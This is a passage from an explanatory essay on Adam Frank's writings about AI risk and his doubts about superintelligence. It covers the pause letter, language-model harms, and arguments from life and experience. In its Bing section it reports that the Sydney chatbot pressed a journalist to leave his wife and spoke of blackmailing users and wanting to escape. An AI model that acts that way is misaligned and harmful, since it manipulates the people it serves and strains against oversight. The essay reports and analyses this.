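# Adam Frank's essays on artificial intelligence and its risks

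## What has Adam Frank written about AI, and where?

Adam Frank is an American astrophysicist at the University of Rochester in New York. He studies how stars form and evolve, and he develops tools for simulating the cosmos. He received his doctorate in physics from the University of Washington in 1992, worked at Leiden and the University of Minnesota, and came to Rochester in 1996. He is better known for his work outside research. He writes for newspapers and magazines, explains space on television, and advised Marvel on the film *Doctor Strange*. He has also written five popular books, according to the University of Rochester's *Adam Frank*, ranging from *The Constant Fire*, on science and religion, to *The Little Book of Aliens*. The one closest to his views on AI is *The Blind Spot*, which he wrote with the physicist Marcelo Gleiser and the philosopher Evan Thompson. According to the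 summary in Observatory's *Adam Frank*, the three hold that science is a highly refined form of human experience and should stop leaving that experience out. Frank also co-founded 13.7: Cosmos and Culture, a blog at the American public broadcaster NPR, and comments on its programme *All Things Considered*, according to Penguin Random House's *Adam Frank*. IAI's *Adam Frank*, a speaker's page at the Institute of Art and Ideas, says he received a Carl Sagan Medal, which planetary scientists give for explaining their field to the public.

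AI is a small part of Frank's work. The University of Rochester lists eighteen of his media appearances between May 2023 and June 2026. Seventeen concern topics such as spacecraft, meteors, eclipses and UFOs, and the other is a newspaper essay about young men and science. None of the five books has AI as its main subject, and his research is on stars. He writes about AI as a physicist with philosophical interests and a large audience, and his arguments about it don't carry the authority he would have on a subject like stellar winds.

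### Four terms

A *large language model* is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. It produces language by making these predictions over and over. ChatGPT runs on models of this kind.

*General intelligence* is the ability to handle many kinds of problems, including unfamiliar ones. A program that can only play chess doesn't have it, even if it beats every grandmaster.

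*Superintelligence* means AI that outperforms the best humans in nearly every field. The definition concerns performance alone, so nothing in it requires the system to be alive or to feel anything. (Whether a thing that is not alive could ever perform like that is close to the heart of Frank's doubts.)

An *existential risk* is a danger that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, for example through a catastrophe that left survivors with no way to recover.

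### Where he discusses danger

Frank was writing about dangerous AI more than a decade before ChatGPT. In 2011 he wrote a column for NPR's 13.7 blog prompted by the death that October of John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who developed the programming language Lisp (Frank, 2011). He began it by asking, "What is going to happen when our machines wake up?" By "wake up" he meant become intelligent and self-aware.

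In the same column, Frank reported that some scientists spoke of a race to develop "good" AI rather than the "bad" kind, and thought failure would make global warming look like "a game of checkers." Frank, who later wrote *Light of the Stars*, a book about humanity's fate on a climate-changed Earth, doesn't say that he shares their view. His own view was that nobody knows what will happen, and that machine intelligence may turn out so different from ours that it leads to entirely new forms of cooperation or antagonism. The only thing he called certain was that humanity would have to learn to share the world with "our silicon children."

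In a short 2011 column prompted by a death, Frank asked *when* machines would wake up and assumed that people would one day live alongside them. By 2026 he was arguing that talk of sentient AI misunderstands what makes living things different. It would be unfair to hold him to the column fifteen years later, but it counts against describing him as a lifelong sceptic about thinking machines.

The title of Frank's next piece, *AI Might Not Kill Us, But It Will Make Us Excruciatingly Boring*, gives the best idea of his tone. The front page of his website lists it as published in THINK, the opinion section of NBC News, on 5 September 2018. The site also has a blog entry for it dated 5 September 2019, but the 2018 date is right, because Frank posted the listing in December 2018. Judging by the title, he thinks AI may not kill us but worries about what it will do to our character.

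Frank's fullest known treatment of AI risk is a 2023 column for Big Think, an online magazine of ideas, so it is the main evidence for which AI dangers he takes seriously. He wrote it the year GPT-4 came out, and he may view the systems of late 2026 differently.

Frank also discussed AI on local radio in the same period. WXXI News' *Astrophysicist Adam Frank on the nature of intelligence* (2023) announced an interview on 24 March 2023 about the new "AI summer", the field's term for a period of excitement and investment, as opposed to the lean "AI winters". The station quoted him on the early researchers, who had hoped to build machines that thought like people. "That is not what happened," he wrote. McCarthy was one of those researchers, so the remark is in a sense a second, less favorable judgment of the man Frank had written about in 2011. The station's summary gave the topic as the nature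 of intelligence and did not mention danger.

### Where he writes about life and mind

The known essays from 2024 on are about subjects other than AI. In *The Universe Is Nothing Without Us*, an essay for The Atlantic, Frank (2024) described how he went into science looking for a truth that transcended humanity and found something he thought more rewarding. The essay belongs with *The Blind Spot*. Its title and subtitle concern science and human experience and don't mention AI.

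Frank returned to The Atlantic in December 2025 with *The Truth Physics Can No Longer Ignore*. In it, he told fellow physicists to give up their "just the particles, ma'am" mentality if they want to understand living things, which he regards as agents that organize and maintain themselves. His doubts about machine intelligence rely on that account of life.

The blogger Jason Kottke linked to the essay, and some readers with physics degrees were scathing. One complained about physicists who stray from their own area without admitting how far out of their depth they are. Kottke had already pointed out that the author is a working physicist. A comment thread is poor evidence of what physicists think of Frank, and writing outside one's field doesn't make one wrong. But if the complaint has any force, it applies more to Frank's writing on AI than to his writing on physics.

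The third essay in this group, *Why organisms are more than machines*, is the one in which Frank addressed superintelligence directly. He opened with what he called "the age of maximum AI hype" and the claim that a superintelligence is about to emerge. He wrote that there are basic technical grounds for doubting that claim, but he set them aside and spent the essay on what separates the living from the lifeless. He presented the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in 1966 that life is more than complicated physics.

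The newsletter version of the Jonas essay is undated, but a closing note places it in Big Think's monthly issue on biology. The contents page, Big Think's *Biology's New Era* (2026), dates that issue to February 2026, which fits Frank's remark that Jonas gave his answer "sixty years ago". Frank does not discuss whether AI is dangerous or give his view on the risk of extinction, though the essay shows that he does not expect superintelligence soon.

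Frank's most recent known statement is another radio interview. *Coming up* (Dawson, Mack and Williams, 2026) announced that on 5 October 2026 he would explain why he thinks most conversations about AI are misguided and what they should focus on. The headline said he doubts "AI's capacity to think". So he still has this doubt after the past three years of progress, though we can't tell from an announcement whether he has new reasons for it.

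### The newspapers and the newsletter

The University of Rochester names the New York Times and the Washington Post among the places Frank writes for. The Times piece on its list, *Why Young Men Are Losing Faith in Science* (Frank, 2025), is about the "manosphere" rather than AI. The manosphere is a loose network of podcasts and male influencers, and Frank has been a guest on some of its most popular shows, including Joe Rogan's. He began the piece with a young man on a plane who loved science podcasts and earnestly told him that science hides the truth on some subjects. Frank argued that such shows can awaken real curiosity but treat science as a debate to win, and that the easiest way to win is to call the scientists liars. He proposed presenting science as a discipline as demanding as boxing or rock climbing.

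AI doesn't come up at all. Frank comes closest when he mentions computers, along with rockets and medicines, as the results of decades of effort.

No newspaper op-ed or newsletter issue by Frank on AI risk has turned up, though either may exist. Two older Times articles that he features on his website are about evidence in physics and about climate. His newsletter, Everyman's Universe, may well have touched on AI at some point, since the university describes it as covering everything from black holes to technology and superheroes.

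### The writings by date

The table includes the two radio interviews because they show what Frank was saying between essays. It also includes the Times essay because readers who see it on the university's list may wonder whether it belongs in the table.

| Date | Outlet | Piece | Subject, and what it contributes on AI | Does it discuss danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October 2011 | NPR, 13.7 blog | Frank on the death of John McCarthy | Conscious machines; expects humanity to share the world with them | Yes, mostly by reporting researchers' fears |
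| 5 September 2018 | NBC News, THINK | *AI Might Not Kill Us, But It Will Make Us Excruciatingly Boring* | AI's effect on people; boredom as the likelier harm | Yes, going by the title |
| 24 March 2023 | WXXI, radio | WXXI News interview | The nature of intelligence; AI did not come to think as people do | Not in the station's summary |
| 2023 | Big Think | Column on AI risk | The dangers of AI; his fullest known statement on them | Yes |
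| March 2024 | The Atlantic | *The Universe Is Nothing Without Us* | Science and human experience; background to his view of mind | Not its subject |
| 3 October 2025 | The New York Times | *Why Young Men Are Losing Faith in Science* | Distrust of science among young men; nothing on AI | No |
| December 2025 | The Atlantic | *The Truth Physics Can No Longer Ignore* | Living things as self-organizing agents; groundwork for his doubts about AI | Not its subject |
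| February 2026 | Big Think | *Why organisms are more than machines* | Hans Jonas on life; doubts that superintelligence is imminent | No |
| 5 October 2026 | WXXI, radio | Interview, as Dawson and colleagues announced it | Doubts that AI can think; finds most talk about AI misguided | Not in the announcement |

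## Which AI dangers does Frank take seriously?

By 5 May 2023, Frank had signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published that March by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The letter had 27,565 signatures by then. In it, the institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to make them stop if they refused. GPT-4, OpenAI's newest large language model, was about a week old when the letter was published.

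In his Big Think column "I signed the 'pause AI' letter, but not for the reasons you think", Frank explained that he signed because he was worried about software that anyone with a browser could already use, not because he feared that machines were about to become conscious.

### The complaints in the column

Frank argued that language models distort our sense of reality. The models predict likely words, and a false sentence can be very likely. For his account of the harms, Frank relies on *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, in which Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) attribute misinformation partly to this statistical method, because it is poorly suited to distinguishing correct information from incorrect. False sentences read as smoothly as true ones, so readers can't tell them apart by style.

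Some evidence for this already existed in GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT. Weidinger and colleagues cite research in which it often answered a question with a common falsehood when the correct answer was a less common string of words.

Frank also complained that the models have no ethical grounding and no sense of cause and effect. Medical advice, for example, requires both. Someone who tells a stranger to stop taking their medicine should know that the stranger will get ill, and should care. In Frank's view, a program that has learned the usual patterns of sentences about medicine does neither.

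Frank's complaint about cause and effect now looks wrong, at least as a claim about what models can do. Fixing a software fault requires working out which line causes which failure, and models now do this routinely. Frank could reply that they do it without understanding anything, which would fit his view that AI lacks agency. But the complaint would then be about the nature of the machine, and it would no longer be obvious why that is a danger. The ethical part is harder to judge. A model can give a decent answer to a moral question, but its developers still can't guarantee that it will behave accordingly.

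Frank's remaining complaint was that companies were rushing out models for fear of falling behind. This complaint does not depend on a theory of mind, and it was shared by the institute, whose letter described an "out-of-control race" among the laboratories.

### The list of harms behind the column

For a fuller account of what could go wrong, Frank turned to the classification by Weidinger and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They sorted 21 risks into six areas and marked each as already observed or anticipated.

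| Area of harm | How the harm arises | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model reproduces unjust or hateful patterns in the text it learned from | A model defines a family as a married man and woman with children |
| Information hazards | The model reveals or works out private or dangerous information | The chatbot Lee Luda gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data |
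| Misinformation | The model rates false or nonsensical text as likely | A user follows bad medical or legal advice |
| Malicious uses | People set out to do harm with the model | Fraudsters produce personalized scams in bulk |
| Human-computer interaction | Users converse with the model as they would with a person | A user overestimates a "human-like" assistant and relies on it unsafely |
| Automation, access and environment | Widely used systems benefit some groups more than others | Automated writing undercuts people who write for a living |

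The document describes risks as they looked in 2021. The team began in autumn 2020 and finished the following summer, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. They called the result a snapshot and expected it to miss risks that would only emerge with time. They also left out models that combine language with images or robotics, risks that depend on capabilities "several years in the future", and anything that depends on superintelligence. Those several years have now roughly passed, so the list is a poor guide to the harm a model can do to people in late 2026. The list also isn't evidence against worries about superintelligence, because the team set those aside without rejecting them.

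Frank took figures for religious bias from a paper by Weidinger and colleagues and mistakenly attributed them to ChatGPT. The paper gives them for GPT-3, which linked "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of test cases and "Jewish" with "money" in 5%. OpenAI trained ChatGPT further, using people's judgments of its answers, before releasing it. The figures therefore support the general point that models pick up prejudice from their training text, but they don't measure how often ChatGPT expressed it.

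The same paper appears in the pause letter's first footnote, alongside Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and the body of the letter includes a question about machines flooding "our information channels with propaganda and untruth". So Frank's reasons were less unexpected than his title suggests. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and one of the best-known signatories, wrote in *The Open Letter Controversy* that many of the others worried at least as much about short-term risk as about long-term risk.

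### Bing, and the robot for grandma

Frank's main illustration was Bing, the search engine Microsoft relaunched in February 2023 with a chatbot that its staff called Sydney. Marcus and Rempel Garner, in *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?*, recount what followed. Kevin Roose of the New York Times was at first in "awe". Then, over two hours of conversation, the chatbot told him it was in love with him and urged him to leave his wife. With other people it talked of harming and blackmailing users, and of wanting to escape. It later emerged that similar incidents had occurred months before the launch.

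It's easy to read this as a machine coming to life, and Frank's point was that this reading gets the danger wrong. Bing was not "waking up". It had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which has no shortage of love letters and stories about trapped machines, and it continued a strange conversation in a strange direction. What should alarm us, if we take his complaints about ethics and causation seriously, is that there was nobody in there to consider what such a message might do to a marriage. Microsoft put the thing in front of the public anyway. (In 2011 Frank had begun a column by asking what happens when the machines do wake up. By 2023 he thought they could do plenty of damage asleep.)

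Frank had been worrying for some time about machines that act out feelings. In *Should You Leave Grandma With The Robot?* (2017), an NPR column carried by the radio station WKMS, he described a lecture by Rana el Kaliouby, the chief executive of Affectiva. The company's software tracked the muscles of a user's face, inferred an emotion from them and adjusted its response. Proposed uses included a robot to keep lonely old people company and a television show that would end differently for each member of the family, depending on how they felt.

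Frank said the real fear should be about "getting human beings wrong, not getting AI right". He found the lecture thrilling but grew more troubled as it went on. A robot companion, he wrote, would let us avoid asking how we came to warehouse the elderly. He expected the technology to find its biggest market in "sales and coercion". It relied on the assumption that an emotion is whatever a camera can read from a face, and he feared that once enough money depended on this assumption, we might stop recognizing any other kind of emotion.

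Frank's 2018 NBC News piece returns to the same lecture. The blogger Jonathan Low reposted the text in November 2019 as *AI Might Not Kill Humans*, with credit to NBC. The word "boring" appears only in the headline, and the piece makes no argument about boredom. Frank criticizes the computational theory of mind, the idea that a person is software running on a brain. He calls it a philosophical position that many technologists mistake for a scientific fact, and says it leaves no room for the vividness of our inner lives. Once you treat people as computers, he argues, only what you can compute and predict about them counts, such as whether last week's credit card use makes them likely to book a Disney cruise. He warns that we could end up among "unconscious machines" that restrict us to lives their algorithms can handle. In response, he argues that a society has the right to reject some technologies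 before they become part of everyday life.

I think the philosophy does less work here than Frank wants it to.

The harms Frank describes come mostly from what companies sell and to whom. A company whose engineers held sound views about consciousness could still sell a robot that left old people more isolated, and someone who firmly believes the computational theory of mind can object to advertisers reading customers' faces.

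Part of this held up as a forecast, though. Frank imagined us leaving grandmothers "and maybe even our kids" with emotional machines, and by early 2023 some people had become attached to a chatbot. Marcus and Rempel Garner report that when Replika, another chatbot company, changed its policies after the Sydney affair, some of its users were acutely distressed. We can't tell from this episode whether the chatbot had made those users' lives better or worse before the change.

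Frank's text doesn't support the headline, but some later evidence does. Chayka (2025), in *A.I. Is Homogenizing Our Thoughts*, reported on studies suggesting that tools such as ChatGPT make people's brains less active and their writing less original. Weidinger and colleagues had earlier described how this might reinforce itself, with models favoring common phrasings, people picking them up, and the next models learning from what those people write.

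### Stopping release instead of training

The letter Frank signed would not have dealt with most of this. The institute wanted laboratories to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 while they and outside experts worked out shared safety rules. It said it did not want a pause on AI development in general. Existing products, including Bing, could have stayed on the market. Frank wanted nearly the reverse, a halt to public release while research continued. That fits his complaints much better, but it would have let a laboratory privately train a far stronger model, which the signatories who feared losing control most wanted to prevent.

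Someone could plausibly sign the letter while wanting something other than what it asks for. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes it as a compromise so watered down that nobody really supported it, and says people signed to back one or another of the positions it combined. The institute wrote in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that not all signatories agreed with the letter completely and "that's OK".

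Frank's version is close to one that Marcus and Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament, published in February 2023, before the letter. They argued that governments should allow research under ethical and safety rules but pause large-scale deployment, such as giving an open-ended chatbot to hundreds of millions of customers. Their model was the drug trial, in which a new medicine goes to a small group first and to larger groups only when regulators have seen enough evidence of safety. Commonweal reported that Marcus also called for a moratorium on deployment, but not on development, at a US Senate hearing that May.

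Critics of the letter mostly addressed concerns other than Frank's, and several of their objections don't apply to him. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, Andrew Ng (2023), a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, dismissed scenarios of runaway AI as unlikely and said that fear of them distracts people from real problems such as bias and lost jobs. Frank's view is much the same. Ng also doubted that six months would make any difference when general intelligence is decades away, but that doesn't matter if the aim is to keep untested chatbots away from the public. Ng's postscript is harder for Frank to answer, because it credits the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan with showing that fears about misinformation have often been overblown.

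Ng wrote that a pause wouldn't work unless governments enforced it, and that it would slow valuable innovation. Both objections also apply to Frank's rule against release. A halt to release would be easier to police than a halt to training, because anyone can see whether a chatbot is open to the public. But users would lose more, because they would have to wait for better systems even after those existed. Ng pointed out that ChatGPT was already useful to hundreds of millions of people. In *Stop the AI Pause*, Orrell, Thierer and Meserole offered an alternative to pausing either training or release, which was to manage the risks with existing legal and regulatory tools and add new ones as needed.

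The strongest objection to Frank comes from Bailey (2023), who defends trial and error in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason. Bailey argues that nobody can foresee how a new technology will fail, so OpenAI is right to release weaker versions and learn from them. A halt to release would prevent that learning. The article opens with a list of failed prophecies, including Bertrand Russell's 1963 estimate that the odds were about three to one against human survival, but this list doesn't weaken Frank's argument because Frank was describing harms that had already begun.

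The Bing case partly supports each side. The public found Sydney's faults quickly, within about a week. But there had been disturbing incidents months earlier, so Microsoft could have learned a good deal without a mass launch. Drug trials also proceed by trial and error, but they expose fewer people to the errors. Bailey makes a good argument against a total ban on release, but it is much weaker against release in stages.

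Another objection concerns Frank's reasons more than his remedy. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, the computer scientist Aaronson asked why, if GPT-4 is dangerous because it is too stupid, a smarter successor wouldn't be safer, and why we shouldn't therefore hurry to build it. A smarter model probably would address some of Frank's complaints, since a better grasp of consequences should lead to less disastrous advice. It is less clear whether it would reduce some of the harms on the 2021 list. Weidinger and colleagues report that larger models memorize more of their training text, which makes leaks of private details more likely. A chatbot that is better at conversation may also be harder for a lonely person to stop using.

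Drug-style trials for chatbots would also need a definition of safety. Marcus and Rempel Garner wanted authorities to decide on each major release from "carefully-delineated evidence of safety". A regulator might well block a model that helps people build weapons but approve one that keeps a grandmother company, so the rule would need a broad definition of danger to cover what bothers Frank.

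## Why does Frank doubt that AI will become superintelligent?

Frank doubts that AI will become superintelligent because of two philosophical arguments, one about human experience and a later one about what it takes to be alive. He set aside his technical grounds for scepticism, so his case depends on these arguments.

### Experience

In *The Blind Spot*, Frank, Gleiser and Thompson (2024) use the history of temperature to explain their main idea. People first knew hot and cold as feelings. Early investigators noticed that liquids expand when things feel hotter, so they sealed liquids in glass tubes and marked off a scale, with boiling water as a fixed point. In the nineteenth century physicists defined temperature without mentioning any particular substance, and later as the average motion of molecules. Frank, Gleiser and Thompson accept all of this, but they object when people conclude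 that the molecules are real and the feeling of heat is a sort of illusion, because nobody could have come up with the concept of temperature without the feeling. They argue that experience makes science possible but is then left out of the scientific picture of the world, much as the optic nerve makes sight possible but leaves a blind spot in the eye.

This argument applies to AI through the computational theory of mind, which Frank had already criticized in his 2018 NBC News piece. The three list the view that the brain's computations produce our experiences as a convenient illusion among the assumptions that make up the blind spot. Anyone who believes that will expect a machine running the right computations to have whatever we have. Frank thinks computation is another useful abstraction that people have mistaken for the thing they abstracted it from.

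The three mention AI in their introduction mainly as one of the challenges facing civilization, alongside climate change, new pandemics and digital surveillance. *The Universe Is Nothing Without Us*, the Atlantic essay Frank published the same month, also gives background to his view of AI but doesn't state it.

He made the connection himself in a Big Think column, one of the few pieces after 2023 in which he wrote about AI directly. Mind Matters (2024) gives its title as *Stop saying that ChatGPT "hallucinates"* and its date as 23 February 2024, shortly before the book came out. People say a chatbot hallucinates when it makes something up, such as a reference to a book that doesn't exist. Frank objects that you have to perceive a world before you can misperceive it. A chatbot has only statistical correlations between symbols, and there is "no one in there to know anything about anything."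 In his view, we are the ones who make a mistake about the world when we use such a machine to answer questions.

Frank may be right about the word "intelligence," but he is describing what goes on inside a chatbot (nothing, in his view), and superintelligence depends on what a system can do. The temperature example is awkward for his argument. A thermometer feels nothing, yet it distinguishes 37 degrees from 38 far better than skin does. People started from the experience of hot and cold to build it, then left that experience out, which is a large part of why it works well. Frank could correctly reply that a thermometer is useless until someone who can feel hot or cold reads it, but that doesn't make the reading less accurate.

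### The argument from life

In *The Truth Physics Can No Longer Ignore*, the Atlantic essay of December 2025, Frank argues from biology instead. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Reductionism, the view that the smallest parts and their laws explain everything, fails for living things.
2. Living things organize themselves. A cell needs its membrane in order to function, and the membrane is itself a product of the cell's functioning.
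3. Only living things use information for purposes of their own. A robot can go looking for a wall plug, but the purpose belongs to the people who built it.
4. Life is the only source of general intelligence that everyone agrees on.
5. So anyone who wants to judge claims about AI has to study life.

That conclusion is modest, since Frank says only that such study "may" reveal limits to what AI can do, and he doesn't discuss whether AI is dangerous. He is bolder in the Jonas essay two months later, where he says claims that superintelligence is about to arrive "run headlong into" Jonas's analysis of life. The premises are much the same in both essays, so the extra confidence has to come from Jonas.

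### What an all-knowing physicist would miss

Jonas argued against an idea of the French physicist Pierre-Simon Laplace, who thought that if you knew the position and momentum of every particle, Newton's laws would let you predict everything that will ever happen. Only a god or a godlike computer could do this, and Jonas asked whether such a god could pick out the living things. It would see atoms gather for a while as rocks, stars or animals and then drift apart. Frank explains that an organism keeps exchanging its atoms with its surroundings, so only its pattern lasts. Jonas thought that no description of a body at a single moment, however detailed, could capture what makes it alive, so his god could not tell a living body from a fresh corpse.

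This seems too quick. Laplace's god knows every moment, so it could watch one body go on replacing its atoms while the other stopped. Even a single moment would let it tell them apart, because blood is moving in only one of the bodies. The god might miss that being alive feels like something, and Jonas meant that too, since he credited even bacteria with some sentience. But then the argument is about experience again, and the thermometer objection still applies.

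If Frank is right on this point, he also loses the easiest reason for ruling out machines, which is that they are made of the wrong stuff. Jaeger (2023) makes a similar case in much more detail in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, and holds that living matter differs from other matter in its organization, not its ingredients. Frank and Jonas agree. But if organization alone can bring something new into the universe, Frank has to show that machines can't have the right organization.

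### Can a computer copy a cell?

Lifeless things such as hurricanes and candle flames can organize themselves, but a cell, Jaeger explains, also makes the parts that keep it going. Its enzymes drive the metabolism that makes more enzymes and supplies the membrane, which maintains the conditions enzymes need to work. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this *autopoiesis*, or self-making. A language model has nothing like it, since factories make its chips and the model doesn't replace those that burn out.

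Frank cites the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who claimed that no computer simulation could fully capture a system that makes and repairs its own parts, as a cell does. Rosen described the cell with mathematical functions. One function stands for metabolism, which turns raw materials into products. The machinery behind it wears out, so a second function uses the products to rebuild it. The second function also wears out, and a third to repair it would only need a fourth. Rosen avoided this regress by having the cell's own products restore the second function, which closes the loop. If any link breaks, the whole organization fails. From this he concluded that the system is not *Turing computable*, meaning that no step-by-step program could reproduce everything it does, even with unlimited time and memory.

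The supposed problem is that each part can be specified only in terms of the others, while a program seems to need somewhere to start. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart disputed Rosen's conclusion by expressing this loop in lambda calculus, a notation for functions that can describe the same computations as a Turing machine. Functions in lambda calculus can take functions as input, including themselves, so a circular definition needn't stop a program from running.

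Jaeger accepts this much. He cites their work among several models in which operations rewrite the program's own rules, and he answers "definitely yes" to whether a program can reproduce self-making at some level. He still finds Rosen's side convincing about a *complete* simulation, and he thinks it extremely unlikely that a self-making program would count as alive. He also makes the fair point that nobody builds language models on these principles. Frank fairly presents Rosen's result as something Rosen claimed, but he doesn't tell his readers that others contest it.

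If Rosen was right, a computer can't be a perfect copy of an organism, but it might still outperform one. In *Science After Super Intelligence* (Nautilus, 2026), Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer recall that the chess computer Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. It did so without simulating his cells. Copying an organism down to its metabolism is probably the hardest way to match what it can do.

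### The robot and the wall plug

So the argument depends on its claim about purpose, for which Frank draws on Jonas's idea of "needful freedom". An organism is free because it holds itself apart from its surroundings, which a rock doesn't do. It is needy because it must keep drawing food and energy from those surroundings or it will break down. Jonas traced all purpose to this condition. A bacterium's purpose is just to stay alive, and more complicated creatures add others, such as maintaining social status or doing science.

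A bacterium has something at stake in feeding that a robot doesn't have in recharging. A bacterium that fails to feed soon dies, whereas a robot with a flat battery is undamaged and can be recharged. Frank could reasonably use this difference to answer the objection that neither chose its goal, since evolution gave the bacterium its hunger just as an engineer programmed the robot to look for wall plugs.

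Even if the robot has no purposes of its own, it's hard to see why that should make it stupid. An accountant who fills in a stranger's tax return serves someone else's purpose, but does the sums as well as they would on their own return.

Jaeger closes this gap with a definition. He lists seven features of general intelligence: reasoning, problem solving, learning, common sense, setting and adjusting one's own goals, coping with ambiguity, and finding new ways to represent what one knows. He argues that only the first three can be put in precise mathematical form, so programs can't have the other four. In his view, a program's goals always come from outside, even when it chooses between tasks without supervision. If general intelligence by definition includes setting your own goals, and programs can't do that, then no program has general intelligence. We should be suspicious of an argument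 that reaches this conclusion without examining a single program. Jaeger accepts that programs may outdo people at specific tasks, but still calls superintelligence a "myth". Yet a system that outdid us at nearly every task would be superintelligent in the usual sense, no matter who picked the tasks.

Other items on the list have not held up well. Jaeger thought that programs couldn't cope with ambiguity, but people now type vague, badly worded requests into chatbots and mostly get what they meant. He could call this mimicry, his name for the whole field, but it still works.

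### One kind of intelligence or a scale?

Frank is right that life is the only source of general intelligence everyone agrees on, but it's a poor basis for a forecast. Until the twentieth century every chess player was alive as well. The word "agrees" also protects the premise more than it should, because it stays true for as long as Frank himself declines to agree, whatever the machines do. (Some people won't even grant him that AI is lifeless. Haseltine (2026), in *A New Form Of Life*, maintains that AI is alive by any working definition that draws on biology. Self-making looks like a definition it would fail.)

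In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) draw nearly the opposite lesson from biology, which they know at least as well as Frank does. They start from a definition they attribute to the psychologist William James, that intelligence is "a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it". By this definition, it doesn't matter where the goal came from, and intelligence is found throughout biology. Researchers have raised tadpoles with an eye on the tail, connected to the spinal cord instead of the brain, and the tadpoles can still learn from what the eye sees. Flatworms lose their heads in water containing barium and then grow new heads that tolerate it, although nothing in their history prepared them for it.

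Pezzulo and Levin put all such systems, including machines, on one scale. They measure a system by its "cognitive light cone", roughly the size in space and time of the largest goal it can pursue. A bacterium tracks the sugar around it, while a person can work to stabilize food prices in the next century. A system only has to steer towards some preferred state, whether or not it knows it has a goal, so Frank's robot would also be on the scale, near the bottom. Frank needs a sharp line between the robot and the bacterium, but Pezzulo and Levin don't think there are many sharp lines in nature. An embryo starts as a cell that chemistry seems enough to explain and develops into something with a mind, but the mind doesn't suddenly appear at any step.

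That doesn't settle the matter in favor of machines. An embryo is alive from start to finish, so its smooth development can't show that a smooth path leads from thermostats to people. Levin's lab also receives money from Astonishing Labs, a company that wants to build AI inspired by biology, so the lab has an interest in the idea that machines can borrow life's methods. Pezzulo and Levin share some of Frank's dissatisfaction with current AI. They ask why no artificial system yet solves problems as flexibly as organisms do, and answer with five design principles from biology, including building a system from parts that are active in their own right.

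But they treat these as things for engineers to copy. Frank wants us to study life because it may show what AI can't do, while Pezzulo and Levin want us to study it because it may show how to build better AI. Even Jaeger predicts that general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come from a biological laboratory. Studying life makes sense on any of these views, so recommending it does little to support one over the others.

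### What AI mathematics shows

In November 2026 Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem concerns two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number. If the top row of the grid is *a*, *b* and the bottom row is *c*, *d*, then the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 20 by 20 grid, either formula has over two quintillion terms. The minus signs in the determinant allow shortcuts that let a computer calculate it in a few thousand steps. Researchers had suspected since the late 1970s that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, but nobody could prove it. The new proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Both come with versions that the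 proof-checking program Lean can verify.

A system with no metabolism, no membrane and nothing at stake found an argument that human experts had missed for more than four decades. In the 2024 column, Frank described a chatbot as "spitting out symbol strings" after a blind statistical search, without a world in which it could make a mistake. The system may still not be conscious. But a proof is also a string of symbols, and a proof checker rejects a wrong one. If blind search can find such an argument, we can't infer much about its limits from calling it blind.

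The proofs are weaker evidence against Jaeger's version of the argument. He distinguishes the *small world* of an algorithm, in which every problem is well defined, from the *large world* of an organism, in which information is scarce and often misleading and it may be unclear what the problem even is. Mathematics is about as small a world as there is, because all the rules are given at the start. So the proofs are a spectacular success at the kind of task Jaeger would expect programs to be good at, and they can't show that a machine would do equally well at running a hospital. They are still some evidence against his list, because a problem that has gone unsolved for decades is usually solved only when someone finds a new way to represent it.

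Frank's best reply would be to distinguish solving problems from having agency. He could say that the models found the proof, but people asked the question and only people care about the answer. Kempes and Krakauer make a similar point in their Nautilus essay, where they write that technology is mostly about optimizing for a task, whereas the aim of science is understanding. They point out that a Bugatti could cover a marathon course in about 12 minutes, roughly ten times faster than the record holder Sebastian Sawe, and nobody thinks this makes the race pointless. More people play chess now than before computers became unbeatable at it.

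This is a good reply to someone who says that AI will make mathematicians' lives meaningless. As a defense of Frank's doubts it gives away too much. The car really is faster. If machines end up ahead of us in every field in the way that cars are ahead of runners, then superintelligence has arrived, and Frank will have been right only that it isn't alive. (Whether something without purposes of its own could still be dangerous is a separate question.)

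The reply also fits poorly with Frank's earlier comment, quoted by WXXI News in March 2023, that the first AI researchers didn't get the humanlike machines they had hoped for. That comment was sensible, and later developments have mostly supported it. But if machines acquired their abilities differently from us, the study of living minds is a doubtful guide to where those abilities will stop.

Frank could turn his view into a prediction by naming something that requires agency and saying that machines will fail at it. One candidate comes from Pezzulo and Levin, who think living things find new problems and set themselves new goals, as well as solving the problems in front of them. For example, somebody had to find the permanent interesting before any machine could settle the question about it. If models answer our questions for years but never pose one that mathematicians want to work on,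 that would be real evidence for Frank's view. He isn't known to have made such a prediction. His latest known statement, the radio interview that Dawson and colleagues announced, came seven weeks before the VP ≠ VNP proofs.

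## Do Frank's doubts answer the warnings of extinction?

Frank's doubts mostly don't answer the warnings. He argues that machines aren't alive and have no purposes of their own, and people who warn of extinction can grant him both points. Their case depends on machines becoming extremely capable, and his arguments do little to rule that out.

### What Frank has said

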